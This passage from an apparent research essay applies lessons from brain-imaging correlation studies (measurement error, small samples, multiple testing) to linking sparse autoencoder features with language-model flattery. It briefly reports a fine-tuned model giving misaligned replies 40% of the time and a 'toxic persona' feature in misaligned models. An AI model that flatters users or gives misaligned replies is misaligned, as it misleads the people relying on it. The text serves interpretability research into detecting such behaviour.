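Researchers could test this by training a second SAE and repeating the search, from ranking the features to the final steering. Comparing the results would be more informative than matching one feature by cosine similarity, because a different feature might work equally well. Training a second SAE with 2.1 million features would take a lot of compute, but the experiment doesn't require a model as large as GPT-4o. Wang and colleagues cite work by Turner and colleagues (2025) in which a 14-billion-parameter model gave misaligned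 replies 40% of the time and was almost always coherent.

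## What brain-imaging studies found about correlating noisy measures

Neuroscientists who study how people's brains relate to their traits also correlate one noisy measurement with another. Their usual method is the brain-wide association study (BWAS), in which they scan many people, measure thousands of properties of each brain, and give each person a test or questionnaire. They then correlate each brain property with the scores across people. For example, they might ask whether people with a thicker cortex in some region score higher on a memory test.

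Brain-imaging studies often measure cortical thickness, the depth of the brain's outer layer at a given point. They also often measure functional connectivity, the correlation between the activity of two brain regions during a scan, usually while the person lies at rest. If the brain is divided into 394 regions, each person has 77,421 connectivity values, one for each pair of regions. Scanning costs about $1,000 an hour, and the median brain-imaging study has had only about 25 participants.

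### Correlations in about 50,000 people

*Reproducible brain-wide association studies require thousands of individuals* (Marek, Tervo-Clemmens and colleagues, 2022) measured the strength of these correlations in three large data sets. The Adolescent Brain Cognitive Development (ABCD) study has 11,874 children aged 9 and 10, the Human Connectome Project has 1,200 young adults, and the UK Biobank has 35,735 adults aged 40 to 69.

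The main analysis used 3,928 ABCD children who had kept still enough in the scanner. Marek and colleagues correlated the children's brain measures with 41 other measures, including cognitive ability and mental health symptoms, which gave about 11 million correlations. The median absolute correlation was 0.01, about the same as the 0.011 expected by chance for unrelated measures in a sample of this size. The strongest 1% were above 0.06. The largest correlation that replicated in separate children was 0.16, which accounts for less than 3% of the variance.

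In samples of 900 people, the three data sets gave similar results. The strongest 1% of correlations between connectivity and fluid intelligence (the ability to solve unfamiliar problems) were at least 0.11 in ABCD, 0.12 in the Human Connectome Project and 0.09 in the UK Biobank. These cutoffs are higher than 0.06 partly because smaller samples produce larger chance correlations. At this sample size, 1% of correlations between unrelated measures would exceed 0.086.

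### Why significant results from small samples are too large

With 25 people, the 99% confidence interval for a correlation extends about 0.52 in either direction. Marek and colleagues repeatedly drew samples of 25 children in the ABCD study and found some pairs of samples in which the same brain network correlated significantly with cognitive ability, but positively in one sample and negatively in the other.

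Looking only at significant results exaggerates the correlations further. A sample of 25 needs a correlation of about 0.40 to reach the usual 5% significance level. If the true correlation is 0.16, a study of that size has about a 12% chance of a significant result, which will be at least 2.5 times as strong as the true correlation. If the true correlation is 0.06, significant results will be more than six times as strong, and about one in five will have the wrong sign. Journals tend to publish significant results, so published correlations will be much stronger than the true ones even if every researcher calculates them correctly.

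Larger samples reduce the inflation of significant correlations slowly. With 1,000 people, half of the significant correlations were still at least twice their size in the full sample. With 1,964 people, only 25% of significant results were significant again in a second sample of the same size, compared with about 5% with fewer than 500 people.

Correcting for the number of tests makes the inflation worse, because only the most exaggerated correlations in a small sample can pass a stricter threshold. Detecting a correlation of 0.06 with 80% probability takes about 2,200 people at the usual 5% level and 9,500 after a Bonferroni correction. Without the correction, though, testing the 77,421 connectivity values alone would produce nearly 3,900 false positives if no real correlations existed.

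For example, Gao and colleagues reported nine correlations between personality traits and properties of brain networks in 71 people. Jajcay, Tomeček and colleagues (2026), in *Replication challenges in linking personality to resting-state functional connectomics*, tested 84 people and replicated none of the nine. They calculate that the original significance threshold would produce about ten false positives across all the tests. When they applied it to their own data, they found a similar number of significant correlations, but different ones.

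Jajcay and colleagues estimated that they had a 75% to 95% chance of detecting each of the original correlations, but this estimate assumes that the published values of 0.32 to 0.41 were correct. If a true correlation was only 0.16, their chance of detecting it was about 20%. Their result is therefore strong evidence against correlations of the published size but weak evidence against smaller ones, and they acknowledge that a subtler link may exist.

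Small samples are still common. *Brain Association Studies in 2024* (Wacker, Paul and Scharfenecker, 2026) reviewed 515 studies and found a median sample of 101 people. Only 5% of the studies were preregistered, meaning that the researchers filed their analysis plan in advance, and 96% reported at least one significant association. A single test with 101 people would detect a true correlation of 0.16 only about 36% of the time. The 96% figure therefore suggests that many studies ran several tests, that studies without significant results often went unpublished, or both.

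### How measurement error shrinks a correlation

The small size of a sample can make a correlation too high or too low. Random measurement error, by contrast, makes it too low on average. The psychologist Charles Spearman had described this attenuation by 1910. Suppose each measured value is a true value plus an error:

$$X = T_X + E_X, \qquad Y = T_Y + E_Y.$$

Here $X$ could be a connectivity value and $Y$ a test score. If the errors are unrelated to each other and to the true values, they add nothing on average to the covariance, which measures how far $X$ and $Y$ vary together:

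$$\text{Cov}(X, Y) = \text{Cov}(T_X, T_Y).$$

The errors do add to the variances. By the definition of reliability, each total variance is the true variance divided by the reliability:

$$\text{Var}(X) = \frac{\text{Var}(T_X)}{R_X}, \qquad \text{Var}(Y) = \frac{\text{Var}(T_Y)}{R_Y}.$$

A correlation is the covariance divided by the square root of the product of the variances. Substituting these expressions gives

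$$r_{\text{observed}} = \frac{\text{Cov}(T_X, T_Y)}{\sqrt{\text{Var}(T_X)\,\text{Var}(T_Y)}}\,\sqrt{R_X R_Y} = r_{\text{true}}\sqrt{R_X R_Y}.$$

Marek and colleagues report a reliability of 0.48 for connectivity in ABCD and 0.90 for the cognitive test. The square root of their product is 0.66, so a true correlation of 0.24 would appear as 0.16. Detecting it in a single test with 80% probability would take about 130 people if both measures were perfectly reliable and about 300 at the reported reliabilities.

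Testing more people brings the estimate closer to 0.16, not to the true correlation of 0.24. A researcher who knows the reliability of both measures can estimate the true correlation by dividing the observed one by 0.66. But this also increases the sampling error by half, and the correction will be wrong if the reliabilities are wrong.

Measurement error only partly explains why the correlations in these data sets are so small. Cortical thickness has a reliability above 0.96, so its measured correlations with cognitive ability should be at least 93% of their true size. These correlations are also weak, so most of the true correlations must be small too.

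The formula can also fail if its assumptions are wrong. For example, head motion distorts connectivity values, and people's tendency to move in the scanner is related to their cognitive ability. The error in the brain measure is then related to the trait, which can make the observed correlation stronger than the true one.

### Unreliable behavioral measures

Many behavioral tests are less reliable than the cognitive test in ABCD. In *How measurement noise limits the accuracy of brain-behaviour predictions*, Gell, Eickhoff and colleagues (2024) studied how lower reliability affects models that predict a person's score from all the connectivity values at once. They added random noise to 550 adults' scores on three reliable measures. The table compares the share of variance the models explained in new people's scores with the share the attenuation formula predicts.

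| Measure | Original reliability | Variance explained | At reliability of about 0.6 | Predicted by the formula |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Total cognition | 0.90 | 0.23 | 0.12 | 0.15 |
| Crystallized cognition | 0.86 | 0.22 | 0.10 | 0.15 |
| Grip strength | 0.93 | 0.19 | 0.10 | 0.12 |

Crystallized cognition means acquired knowledge, such as vocabulary. Accuracy fell by about half on all three measures, more than the formula predicts. One likely reason is that the noise makes the scores of new people harder to predict and also gives the model worse data to learn from.

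The results also became less predictable. Gell and colleagues created 100 noisy versions of the grip-strength scores with a reliability of 0.46. The variance explained ranged from 0.12 to slightly below zero, which is worse than guessing the average for everyone. A researcher with only one of these versions could conclude that the prediction worked well or that it failed completely.

The same pattern appeared across 36 real behavioral measures in the Human Connectome Project, where reliability correlated with prediction accuracy at 0.62. The models explained less than 2% of the variance in every measure with a reliability below 0.6. This correlation alone doesn't prove that unreliability lowers accuracy, because more reliable measures might also have stronger true links to the brain. The experiment with added noise is better evidence because it changes a measure's reliability without changing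 what it measures.

Low reliability also reduces the benefit of a larger sample. Gell and colleagues trained models on between 250 and 4,450 people from the UK Biobank. When they predicted age, 652 people measured with a reliability of 0.81 gave about the same accuracy as the full sample measured with a reliability of 0.49. Higher reliability helped less for grip strength, which has a weaker link to connectivity. The more reliable sample had to be at least half as large as the less reliable one to match its accuracy. More people always improved the predictions, but the improvement was small for three cognitive tests with reliabilities between 0.62 and 0.67.

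### Unreliable brain measures

The reliability of a connectivity value depends on the length of the scan and on how researchers remove the effects of head motion. Many researchers delete the parts of a scan in which the person moved, which is called censoring. *Excessive data censoring in fMRI undermines individual precision and weakens brain-behavior associations* (Mejia, Hwang and colleagues, 2026) found that losing data often did more harm than leaving the motion in. Correlations between connectivity and cognitive ability were about 30% too small with 30-minute scans, an advanced cleaning method and no censoring, and more than 75% too small with five-minute scans, a simpler cleaning method and aggressive censoring.

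Marek and colleagues censored the ABCD scans strictly, which excluded most of the children. When they relaxed the censoring and kept 9,753 children, the strongest 1% of correlations still started at about 0.06. Strict censoring is therefore unlikely to be the main reason their correlations were small.

Mejia and colleagues also calculated how reliability affects the sample size a study needs. In their example, the true correlation is 0.5. A study using one of the most reliable connectivity values (0.80) needs about 1,100 people to get an estimate as precise as a study of 1,500 people using one of the least reliable (0.23).

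Correlations in real brain-wide studies are much smaller than 0.5. If the true correlation is 0.1, the formula gives almost no difference in precision, with 1,484 people on the more reliable measure equivalent to 1,500 on the less reliable one. Reliability still strongly affects the chance of detecting the correlation, because a less reliable measure makes the observed correlation smaller. Detecting a true correlation of 0.1 with 80% probability takes about 1,050 people with the more reliable measure and 3,650 with the less reliable one.

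### Study designs that raise replicability

A correlation also depends on how much the people in the sample differ. Suppose a brain measure rises by 0.1 units for each unit of a trait, and the rest of its variation has a standard deviation of 1. If the trait has a standard deviation of 1, the correlation is 0.10. If researchers choose people so that the trait's standard deviation is 2, the correlation is 0.20, although the relationship between trait and brain is the same. The number of people needed to detect the correlation falls from about 790 to about 200.

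Kang, Seidlitz and colleagues (2024), in *Study design features increase replicability in brain-wide association studies*, tested this on real data from the UK Biobank. They compared samples of mostly middle-aged people with samples of mostly the youngest and oldest. Choosing from the extremes made the effect of age on gray matter volume 60% larger. Fewer than 100 people were then enough for 80% replicability, compared with about 200 in the other design.

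Age has an unusually strong effect on the brain, so Kang and colleagues also tried cognitive scores, mental health and other measures in the ABCD data. Sampling the extremes increased the effect size in 72% of the associations. In more than half, the increase was at least 1.4-fold, which reduced the required sample by a factor of at least 1.8. Researchers could test many people cheaply and scan only those with very high or very low scores. The resulting correlation overstates the one in the general population unless the researchers reweight the data. The method can also miss a relationship in which both extremes differ from the middle in the same direction.

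Scanning the same people more than once had mixed results. In a data set on Alzheimer's disease, a second scan increased the effect of age on gray matter by 156%, and further scans added little. But in ABCD, repeated measurements weakened many associations between brain structure and behavior. Poor sleep or the time of day can change a child's test score from one visit to the next, but gray matter volume doesn't follow these changes. Common statistical models assume that changes within a person have the same relationship to the brain as differences between people, so they average a weak association with a stronger one. Kang and colleagues largely avoided this weakening by estimating the two associations separately.

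### Whether studies always need thousands of people

The most direct challenge to Marek and colleagues concerned multivariate prediction, in which a model combines many brain measures to predict one trait. In their study, the best multivariate model's predictions of crystallized intelligence correlated at 0.39 with the real scores of new people, while the best single connection reached 0.16. But the multivariate models did much worse on new people than on the people used to train them, with an average correlation of 0.17 compared with 0.46.

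Spisak, Bingel and Wager (2023), in *Multivariate BWAS can be replicable with moderate sample sizes*, object to judging a model on its own training data. When they shuffled the scores so there was nothing to learn, testing a model on its training data still gave a correlation of about 0.5. Cross-validation avoids this problem by repeatedly training the model on part of the sample and testing it on the rest. With cross-validation and a different prediction method, they got replicable results for five of six measures in the Human Connectome Project, with samples of 75 to 500 people.

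Tervo-Clemmens, Marek and colleagues (2023), in *Reply to: Multivariate BWAS can be replicable with moderate sample sizes*, ran the same code on 64 associations in ABCD. When they trained each model on 1,000 people, 31% of the associations replicated, compared with 14% for 500 people and none for 75. They also point out that five of the six original measures were closely related cognitive scores and the sixth was age, so those measures don't represent the field as a whole.

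Reliability may explain part of the disagreement. Marek and colleagues give connectivity reliabilities of 0.79 for the Human Connectome Project, which has 60 minutes of resting scans per person, and 0.48 for ABCD, which has 20. By the attenuation formula, this difference alone should make correlations about 22% smaller in ABCD. Accuracy in predicting cognitive ability was about 40% lower. The rest of the drop could come from ABCD's younger and more diverse participants or its many scanners. This comparison is rough because the reliabilities describe single connections, while the models combine thousands.

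Later estimates for multivariate methods mostly fall between these positions. *Replicability of multivariate brain-behaviour associations depends on clinical profile* (2026) reports that models linking sets of brain and behavioral measures in the UK Biobank needed at least 487 people to do better than models fitted to shuffled data. A study of a few hundred people may therefore detect the stronger associations, but it will miss most of the weaker ones.

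Predicting a trait is also easier than identifying the brain areas responsible for it. *From maps to models* (2026) examined how much prediction models change when they are trained on different people. The reliability of the models' weights on brain areas was at most 0.5 for every measure with 1,000 people, and still at most 0.75 with 10,000. Two models could therefore predict a trait about equally well but rely on different brain areas.

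Both sides agree that within-person designs can work with small samples. These studies compare the same person's brain in different conditions, such as with and without pain, so stable differences between people's brains cancel out. Spisak and colleagues cite a pain model trained on only 20 people that had large effects in more than 600 others from 20 separate studies. *Effect sizes in human functional neuroimaging* (2026), which analyzes data from 52,979 people, also finds that within-person task studies can detect effects with fewer than 50 participants, while even some of the strongest local differences between people require more than 500. But a within-person study of pain can't explain why some people are more sensitive to it than others, which is the kind of question brain-wide association studies try to answer.

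## What the noise does to a correlation between a feature and a disposition

The attenuation formula from brain imaging also gives a first estimate for language models. Suppose a researcher measures one feature's average activation in many models, gives each model a flattery test, and correlates the two sets of numbers. Assume that the true correlation is 0.5, the reliability of the feature measure is 0.5, and the reliability of the flattery score is 0.6. All three values are assumptions chosen for illustration. The correlation she can expect to observe is

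$$r = 0.5\sqrt{0.5 \times 0.6} \approx 0.27.$$

A feature that accounts for 25% of the true variance in flattery would therefore appear to account for only 7.5%.

### How many models the study needs

The sampling error of a correlation depends on the size of the correlation. Fisher's transformation, $\frac{1}{2}\ln\frac{1+r}{1-r}$, mostly removes this dependence. With $n$ models, its variance is about $1/(n-3)$, as explained in *Improved procedures and computer programs for equivalence assessment of correlation coefficients*. For an 80% chance of a significant result, the researcher needs about

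$$n = \left(\frac{z_\alpha + 0.84}{\frac{1}{2}\ln\frac{1+r}{1-r}}\right)^2 + 3$$

models, where $z_\alpha$ is 1.96 for a single test at the usual 5% level.

If both measures were perfect, she would observe a correlation of 0.5 and need about 29 models. *Sample size determination and power analysis using the G\*Power software* gives the same number in a worked example. With the assumed reliabilities, the observed correlation would be 0.27 and she would need about 102 models. With only 25 models, as in Contreras's questionnaire study, she would have about a 26% chance of a significant result.

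These numbers apply to one feature chosen in advance. If she tests all 16,384 features of an SAE with a Bonferroni correction, $z_\alpha$ rises to 4.67 and she needs about 387 models. With perfect measures, the same search would need 104. The noise and the search each multiply the required number by about 3.5, and together they multiply it by 13.

### The largest correlation among irrelevant features

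A researcher with 25 models might still find a feature with an impressive correlation, because some irrelevant features will match the scores by luck. If a feature is unrelated to the scores and both are normally distributed, the squared correlation follows a known distribution, which *Efficient Test-based Variable Selection for High-dimensional Linear Models* (2017) states as

$$r^2 \sim \text{Beta}\left(\frac{1}{2},\ \frac{n-2}{2}\right).$$

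With 25 models, an irrelevant feature has about a 1 in 10,000 chance of a correlation stronger than 0.7 in either direction. Among 16,384 independent features of this kind, one or two can be expected to pass that mark. The median of the largest correlation is the value $c$ that solves

$$P(|r| > c) = 1 - 0.5^{1/16{,}384}.$$

| Models | Typical largest correlation by chance |
| --- | --- |
| 25 | 0.72 |
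| 102 | 0.39 |
| 387 | 0.21 |

In the worked example, the relevant feature has an expected correlation of 0.27. With 25 models, about 3,000 irrelevant features would have a stronger correlation. Even with 102 models, at least one irrelevant feature usually would.

The largest chance correlation depends less on the number of features than on the number of models. *Challenges of Big Data Analysis* (2013) simulates this maximum for 60 cases with 800 or 6,400 variables. The formula above gives a typical maximum of 0.42 for 800 variables and 0.48 for 6,400.

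Related SAE features tend to rise and fall together across models, which lowers the largest correlation expected by chance, but perhaps not by much. If the 16,384 features behaved like 1,000 independent ones, the largest chance correlation with 25 models would still typically be 0.63.

Combining several features makes the problem worse. In *Are Discoveries Spurious?*, Fan, Shao and Zhou (2015) describe a model that selected 25 of 47,292 genetic measurements to predict the activity of one gene in 90 people, and its predictions correlated at 0.92 with the real values. Fan and colleagues argue that such a fit is unimpressive if it falls below the 95th percentile of the best fits that equally wide searches find in unrelated data. For a single best feature in 25 models, that percentile is a correlation of about 0.79.

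They also give a method for correlated variables. A simpler check is to shuffle the flattery scores among the models many times, rerun the whole search after each shuffle, and record the largest correlation. This preserves the relationships among the features, but it assumes that any model could equally well have received any other model's score, which is false if some models are closely related.

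### One frozen SAE has no seed noise

The worked example treats an unreliable feature as a true value plus a random error that differs from model to model. Part of the noise in a feature measure fits this description, because each model's average activation depends somewhat on the choice of prompts, and using more prompts would reduce the error.

Once trained, an SAE always gives the same feature activations for the same model activations. A researcher who measures a feature twice on the same text with the same SAE will therefore get a correlation of almost exactly 1 between the two measurements, even if the feature varies a lot across seeds. Seed variation makes it uncertain which dictionary she should have used, and repeating the measurement with one SAE can't reveal that.

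Suppose she trains a second SAE, finds the matching feature, and gets a correlation of 0.5 between the two features across models. It would be tempting to call 0.5 the reliability and correct for it. But the two features are separate variables, and each has its own correlation with flattery. If feature A correlates at $b$ with flattery and at $a$ with feature B, the correlation between B and flattery can lie anywhere in the range

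$$ab \pm \sqrt{(1-a^2)(1-b^2)}.$$

With $a = b = 0.5$, the correlation between feature B and flattery could be anywhere from −0.5 to 1. The attenuation formula gives a single answer only because it assumes that A and B share one true value and that whatever is unique to each is unrelated to flattery.

When that assumption holds, averaging over seeds helps. The average of $m$ matching features, each with reliability $R$, has a reliability of

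$$\frac{mR}{1 + (m-1)R}.$$

Averaging the feature over five SAEs would raise its reliability from 0.5 to 0.83, and the expected correlation in the worked example from 0.27 to 0.35. This assumes that the five SAEs' features measure the same thing, which the researcher can test by correlating each feature with flattery separately. If the correlations differ by more than prompt sampling can explain, the features don't measure the same thing, and their average has no clear meaning.

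### Features that are missing from a run

The formula fails in a different way when a feature has no match in another SAE. Suppose a feature tracks flattery, has a reappearance probability of 0.5, and measures flattery perfectly whenever an SAE contains it. With a score reliability of 0.6, the feature will appear in half of all SAEs, with an expected correlation of 0.39, and be missing from the rest. Counting the missing cases as zero gives an average of about 0.19 over many SAEs, but no individual SAE has that expected correlation.

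If an SAE contains the feature, about 50 models give an 80% chance of detecting its correlation with the disposition. Half of the SAEs lack the feature, so a researcher with one SAE has a 40% chance, which more models can raise to 50% at most. Training three SAEs gives an 88% chance that at least one contains the feature, but the chance is 14% for a feature with a reappearance probability of 0.05.

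A high cosine similarity does not guarantee that an SAE has learned a usable version of a feature. *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* (2026) compares a well-tuned TopK SAE with a deliberately bad one, using 22 known features. In the bad SAE, 17 of the 22 matched features were never active when the known feature appeared by itself. One of these had a cosine similarity of 0.92 with its target, so a researcher who relied on it would have recorded zero activation for every input that contained only the known feature. Better matches did have more specific effects on average, with a correlation of 0.66 between cosine similarity and the logarithm of specificity.

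Two runs can recover the same subspace with different directions, so a feature can be missing from the second SAE even though its information is still there. In that case, the correlation with flattery may be spread over several features of the second SAE, each more weakly correlated than the original. Correcting any one of them for unreliability would not recover the original correlation.

### Related models are not independent cases

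The sample-size formula also assumes that every model is an independent case. The easiest way to get 102 models with comparable features is to fine-tune one base model many times and apply the same SAE to every version. But two versions trained on similar data will probably resemble each other in both feature activation and flattery, so the second adds little evidence.

Suppose the 102 models come from 17 data sets, with six training runs on each. Assume that two models trained on the same data have a correlation of 0.8 on both measures, and that models trained on different data are independent. For a feature that is unrelated to flattery, the variance of the observed correlation then grows by a factor of about

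$$1 + (6 - 1) \times 0.8 \times 0.8 = 4.2.$$

The 102 models provide about as much information as 24 independent ones. If the researcher ignores this, a test meant to have a 5% false positive rate will have a rate of about 35%. If she accounts for it, her chance of detecting the correlation of 0.27 drops from 80% to about 25%.

Extra training runs help measure how much behavior varies between seeds. But to test whether a feature explains differences between models, a researcher would do better to fine-tune on more data sets and train once or twice on each.

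Linguists have the same problem with human languages, which inherit many properties from common ancestors. *Computational Typology* (2025) handles it with a statistical model that has one component for each language family and another for each language. Its example relates the position of affixes to that of prepositions and postpositions. The results show a positive correlation across families but leave it unclear whether one also exists within them. A similar analysis for AI models could separate differences between training data sets from differences between runs on the same data.

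No correction can remove the result's dependence on the base model. All 102 versions started from the same weights, so even a strong result would show only that the feature tracks flattery among versions of that model. To extend the claim, the researcher would need to test other base models, and she could not match features across base models by comparing directions.

### What is easier with models than with people

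In other ways, models are much easier to study than people. Brain scans are expensive, and people get tired, remember the questions, and change between visits. A researcher can reset a model, give it hundreds of new prompts, and repeat the test with different wording.

In the earlier example, where the models' true rates had a standard deviation of 10 points, 30 responses per model gave a reliability of 0.6, and 180 would give 0.9. For 102 models, this raises the total from 3,060 responses to 18,360, which is a modest amount of computing for small models. More testing can therefore often raise low reliability, at least when the noise comes from prompts and sampled replies. The extra responses should cover several wordings, because a single wording would still limit the result, as would a biased judge.

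The table compares several changes to the worked example. The first four rows assume the original reliabilities. The last column is the number of independent models needed for an 80% chance of a significant result.

| Study design | Expected correlation | Models needed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| One feature chosen in advance | 0.27 | 102 |
| Ten candidate features | 0.27 | 172 |
| 8,500 stable features | 0.27 | 368 |
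| All 16,384 features | 0.27 | 387 |
| One feature, six times as many responses | 0.34 | 67 |
| One feature, averaged over five SAEs | 0.35 | 60 |
| One feature, both improvements | 0.43 | 40 |

Choosing the feature in advance helps most. Collecting six times as many responses helps nearly as much as training five SAEs and usually takes less compute, because each new SAE has to be trained on hundreds of millions or billions of tokens. The row for five SAEs is optimistic because it is calculated as if every SAE contains the feature and the seed-specific parts are unrelated to flattery.

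### Several seeds or only stable features

*Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on how neural networks work internally, recommends reporting feature stability alongside reconstruction error. It also says that pooling results over several seeds makes a finding more robust but takes more compute. Researchers can save some of that compute by running the language model once and training every SAE on the saved activations.

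As with the toxic persona feature, repeating the whole search in each SAE is more informative than looking for matches to one feature. However, with 25 models, reporting only the best feature from five SAEs (81,920 independent features) raises the typical largest chance correlation from 0.72 to about 0.77. The researcher should report the result for every SAE, including those where the search finds nothing.

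Agreement between seeds can also give false confidence. Suppose a stable feature's average activation correlates with the flattery scores of 25 models by chance. Its counterparts in four other SAEs will be active on nearly the same tokens, so they will have nearly the same average activations in those models and nearly the same correlation. Finding the correlation with all five seeds shows that it doesn't depend on one dictionary, but adds almost no evidence that it would hold in new models.

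Restricting the search to stable features removes those that another researcher could not find, but it barely makes the statistical test easier. Excluding about half of the 16,384 features reduces the required number of models only from 387 to 368, because the significance threshold changes slowly with the number of tests.

The classifier by Lim and colleagues predicts stability from a single run, which could reduce the compute needed for screening, but its AUROC of 0.869 still allows many errors. If its scores are normally distributed with equal spread in both classes, a cutoff that keeps 90% of the stable features will also keep about 38% of the unstable ones. The classifier is accurate enough for choosing which features to examine first, but not for certifying that a particular feature is stable.

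### Subspaces and linear probes

If unstable features share a stable subspace, a researcher could measure the subspace instead of its individual features, for example by calculating how much of each activation lies within it. The result might depend less on the seed, but it would also be less specific. The subspace of unstable features in GPT-2 has roughly 500 dimensions, so a change in its total activity could reflect many different things.

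She could instead look for the combination of directions within the subspace that best predicts flattery. But with 25 models, any 24 directions whose average activations vary independently across the models, plus a constant, can fit any 25 scores exactly. A subspace is useful for this purpose only if it has far fewer dimensions than there are models, or if she finds the combination from other data.

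The researcher can do that by training a linear probe on thousands of replies from one model, each labeled as flattering or not, and then applying it to the other fine-tuned versions. This gives one number for each model and one correlation to test, so she doesn't have to search over 16,384 features. The probe also doesn't require an SAE.

According to Barez and colleagues, supervised methods such as probes often outperform SAEs at detecting and steering concepts when labels are available. Jedryszek and Crook cite a large comparison by Kantamneni and colleagues (2025) in which probes built on SAE features had no consistent advantage over strong baselines that read the activations directly. Researchers measuring a known disposition should therefore prefer an SAE feature only if it outperforms a probe.

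Probes have their own weaknesses. They depend on which replies the researcher collects and who labels them. If the judge mistakes politeness for flattery, the probe will learn to detect politeness. Probes for correct answers also transferred poorly to new sets of questions. A probe can detect only a concept someone thought to label, whereas an SAE might reveal an unexpected one, such as the toxic persona feature found in misaligned models.

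Each method can also be used to check the other. Barez and colleagues describe how a probe can reveal feature absorption. If the probe responds strongly to a reply but the SAE's flattery feature is inactive, and another active feature has a direction similar to the probe's, that other feature may have absorbed part of the concept. The flattery feature's average activation would then be too low in models that often produce such replies. This error is systematic, so averaging over more similar prompts would not remove it.

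### Choosing and testing features on separate data

A researcher can avoid much of the penalty for searching by choosing the feature on one set of data and testing it on another, because chance matches in the test data then can't influence her choice. An irrelevant feature that reached a correlation of 0.72 in the first set would have an expected correlation of zero in the second.

But splitting the models into two groups requires many models. Suppose a researcher has 204 models and uses half of them to choose features. In those 102 models, about 87 irrelevant features would have correlations above 0.27. She would have to keep roughly the top 90 features to have even a 50% chance of including the relevant one. Testing that many candidates would take about 235 more models, but she would have only 102 left.

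It is easier to choose the feature using a different kind of data. She could compare flattering and honest replies within one model, where additional replies are easy to generate, and then test only the best candidate across models. *Harnessing slow event-related fMRI to investigate trial-level brain-behavior relationships during object identification* uses a similar strategy. It selects small brain regions by their average response to the task, then correlates their activity with reaction times. Because the selection doesn't use the correlation under study, it doesn't inflate that correlation.

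The weakness of this strategy is that the best feature within a model may not explain differences between models. Before choosing how to search, the researcher has to decide whether she wants to explain variation within a model or between models.

The test set should also contain new prompts and, ideally, new training data sets. If the same 44 prompts are used both to rank the features and to measure the behavior, a feature could succeed because of something peculiar to those prompts. Holding out models but reusing the prompts would not reveal this.

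### Steering and removing features

Researchers can come close to changing one feature of a model while leaving everything else the same, which they can't do with a person's brain. They can then compare replies from one model with and without the change, so the unit of the study becomes the reply instead of the model. If steering with a feature raises the rate of flattery from 30% to 40%, detecting the increase with 80% probability takes about 350 prompts in each condition and no other models.

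Steering is too slow to replace the first search. Testing 16,384 features on 350 prompts each would take nearly six million replies, even without trying different steering strengths. Explanation scores can't narrow the search much, because they poorly predict whether steering with a feature will change what the model writes. In the ordinary SAE that Jedryszek and Crook trained on Pythia 70M, the rank correlation between a feature's explanation score and its steering success was 0.06. In their regularized SAE it was 0.14, which is statistically significant but still very weak.

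Barez and colleagues recommend three causal checks for a feature:

- Necessity. Removing the feature should remove the behavior. If it doesn't, other features may be able to produce the same behavior.
- Sufficiency. Activating only this feature should produce the behavior.
- Specificity. The effect should match the concept and not extend to unrelated behavior.

Steering mainly tests the second, and its result depends on the chosen strength. Li removes features when comparing seeds because removal has no strength to tune.

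The effects of interventions are noisy too. Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, studied circuits in GPT-2 and two small Llama models. Circuits are small networks of model components that together perform a task. A component's causal effect varied widely between inputs, even when they calculated it exactly. Faster approximations added more noise, and small changes to the data or settings produced very different circuits. They recommend repeating the full analysis on many resampled data sets and reporting how much the results differ. The same procedure would work for SAE features, though these may be more or less stable than circuits.

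Lin warns that causal conclusions drawn from an unreliable measure rest on noise. In steering experiments, different kinds of error affect the result differently. Random variation between replies makes the estimated effect less precise but doesn't bias it. Judging errors can shrink the estimate. If a judge mislabels 10% of flattering replies and 10% of honest ones, a true increase in flattery of 10 percentage points will appear as 8. Errors that depend on the intervention are worse. A judge might mistake the odd style of steered replies for flattery, so that steering seems to increase flattery when it only makes the model write strangely.

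Steering also doesn't explain why models differ. A more direct test would set the feature's activation to the same level in fine-tuned versions that flatter at different rates. If the differences in flattery shrink, the feature accounts for part of them. This test is feasible with one SAE and one base model, and brain-imaging studies have no equivalent.

### Whether unstable features matter for dispositions

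One objection is that most of these precautions are unnecessary. Gerasimov and colleagues found that removing unstable features did little harm to an SAE's reconstruction or to GPT-2's predictions. Unstable features also tend to respond to spelling, while stable ones more often respond to phrases and grammar. If a disposition depends on meaning and context, nearly all the features related to it might be stable, and researchers could ignore the unstable ones.

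This is a reasonable guess, but the masking test doesn't establish it, because an average over ordinary web text hides rare behaviors. If an unstable feature is active on one token in 100,000 and removing it raises the prediction loss on those tokens by 1, the average loss rises by only 0.00001. The test also removed randomly chosen groups of features, so it measured the effect of unstable features as a class, and a few of them could still have large effects on particular behaviors.

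The choice of language model also matters, because GPT-2 was not trained as an assistant and so has no settled way of treating users that a feature could explain. Nobody appears to have repeated the masking test on flattery, deception or any other disposition in a chat model.

Some training methods already drop features that have little influence on prediction. Jedryszek and Crook describe one by Martin-Linares and Ling (2025), which trains an SAE in repeated cycles and keeps only the features that contribute most to predicting the next token. A core of 197 features out of about 65,000 persisted. That core may describe ordinary text efficiently, but the selection rule would tend to discard a feature that matters only in rare situations.

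Jedryszek and Crook's steering results give the objection some indirect support. Their regularized SAE was more stable and easier to steer with, but they compared two whole SAEs rather than stable and unstable features within one SAE. Their judge looked for changes related to each feature's explanation, and many of those explanations would describe a topic or a kind of word. The result may therefore be weak evidence about dispositions.

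A direct test would adapt the masking experiment to behavior. Researchers could train several SAEs on a chat model and classify the features of one by how often they recur in the others. They would replace the model's activations with that SAE's reconstruction, run a flattery test, and then repeat it without the unstable features. For comparison, they would remove stable features that are equally active on the same prompts. The baseline has to be the full reconstruction because replacing the original activations can itself change the model's behavior.

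Researchers could safely skip unstable features if removing them left scores for flattery and several other dispositions unchanged in several models. For now, the small effect of these features on web text is a good reason to examine stable features first, but it does little to justify rejecting an unstable feature that has already changed a model's behavior on new prompts.
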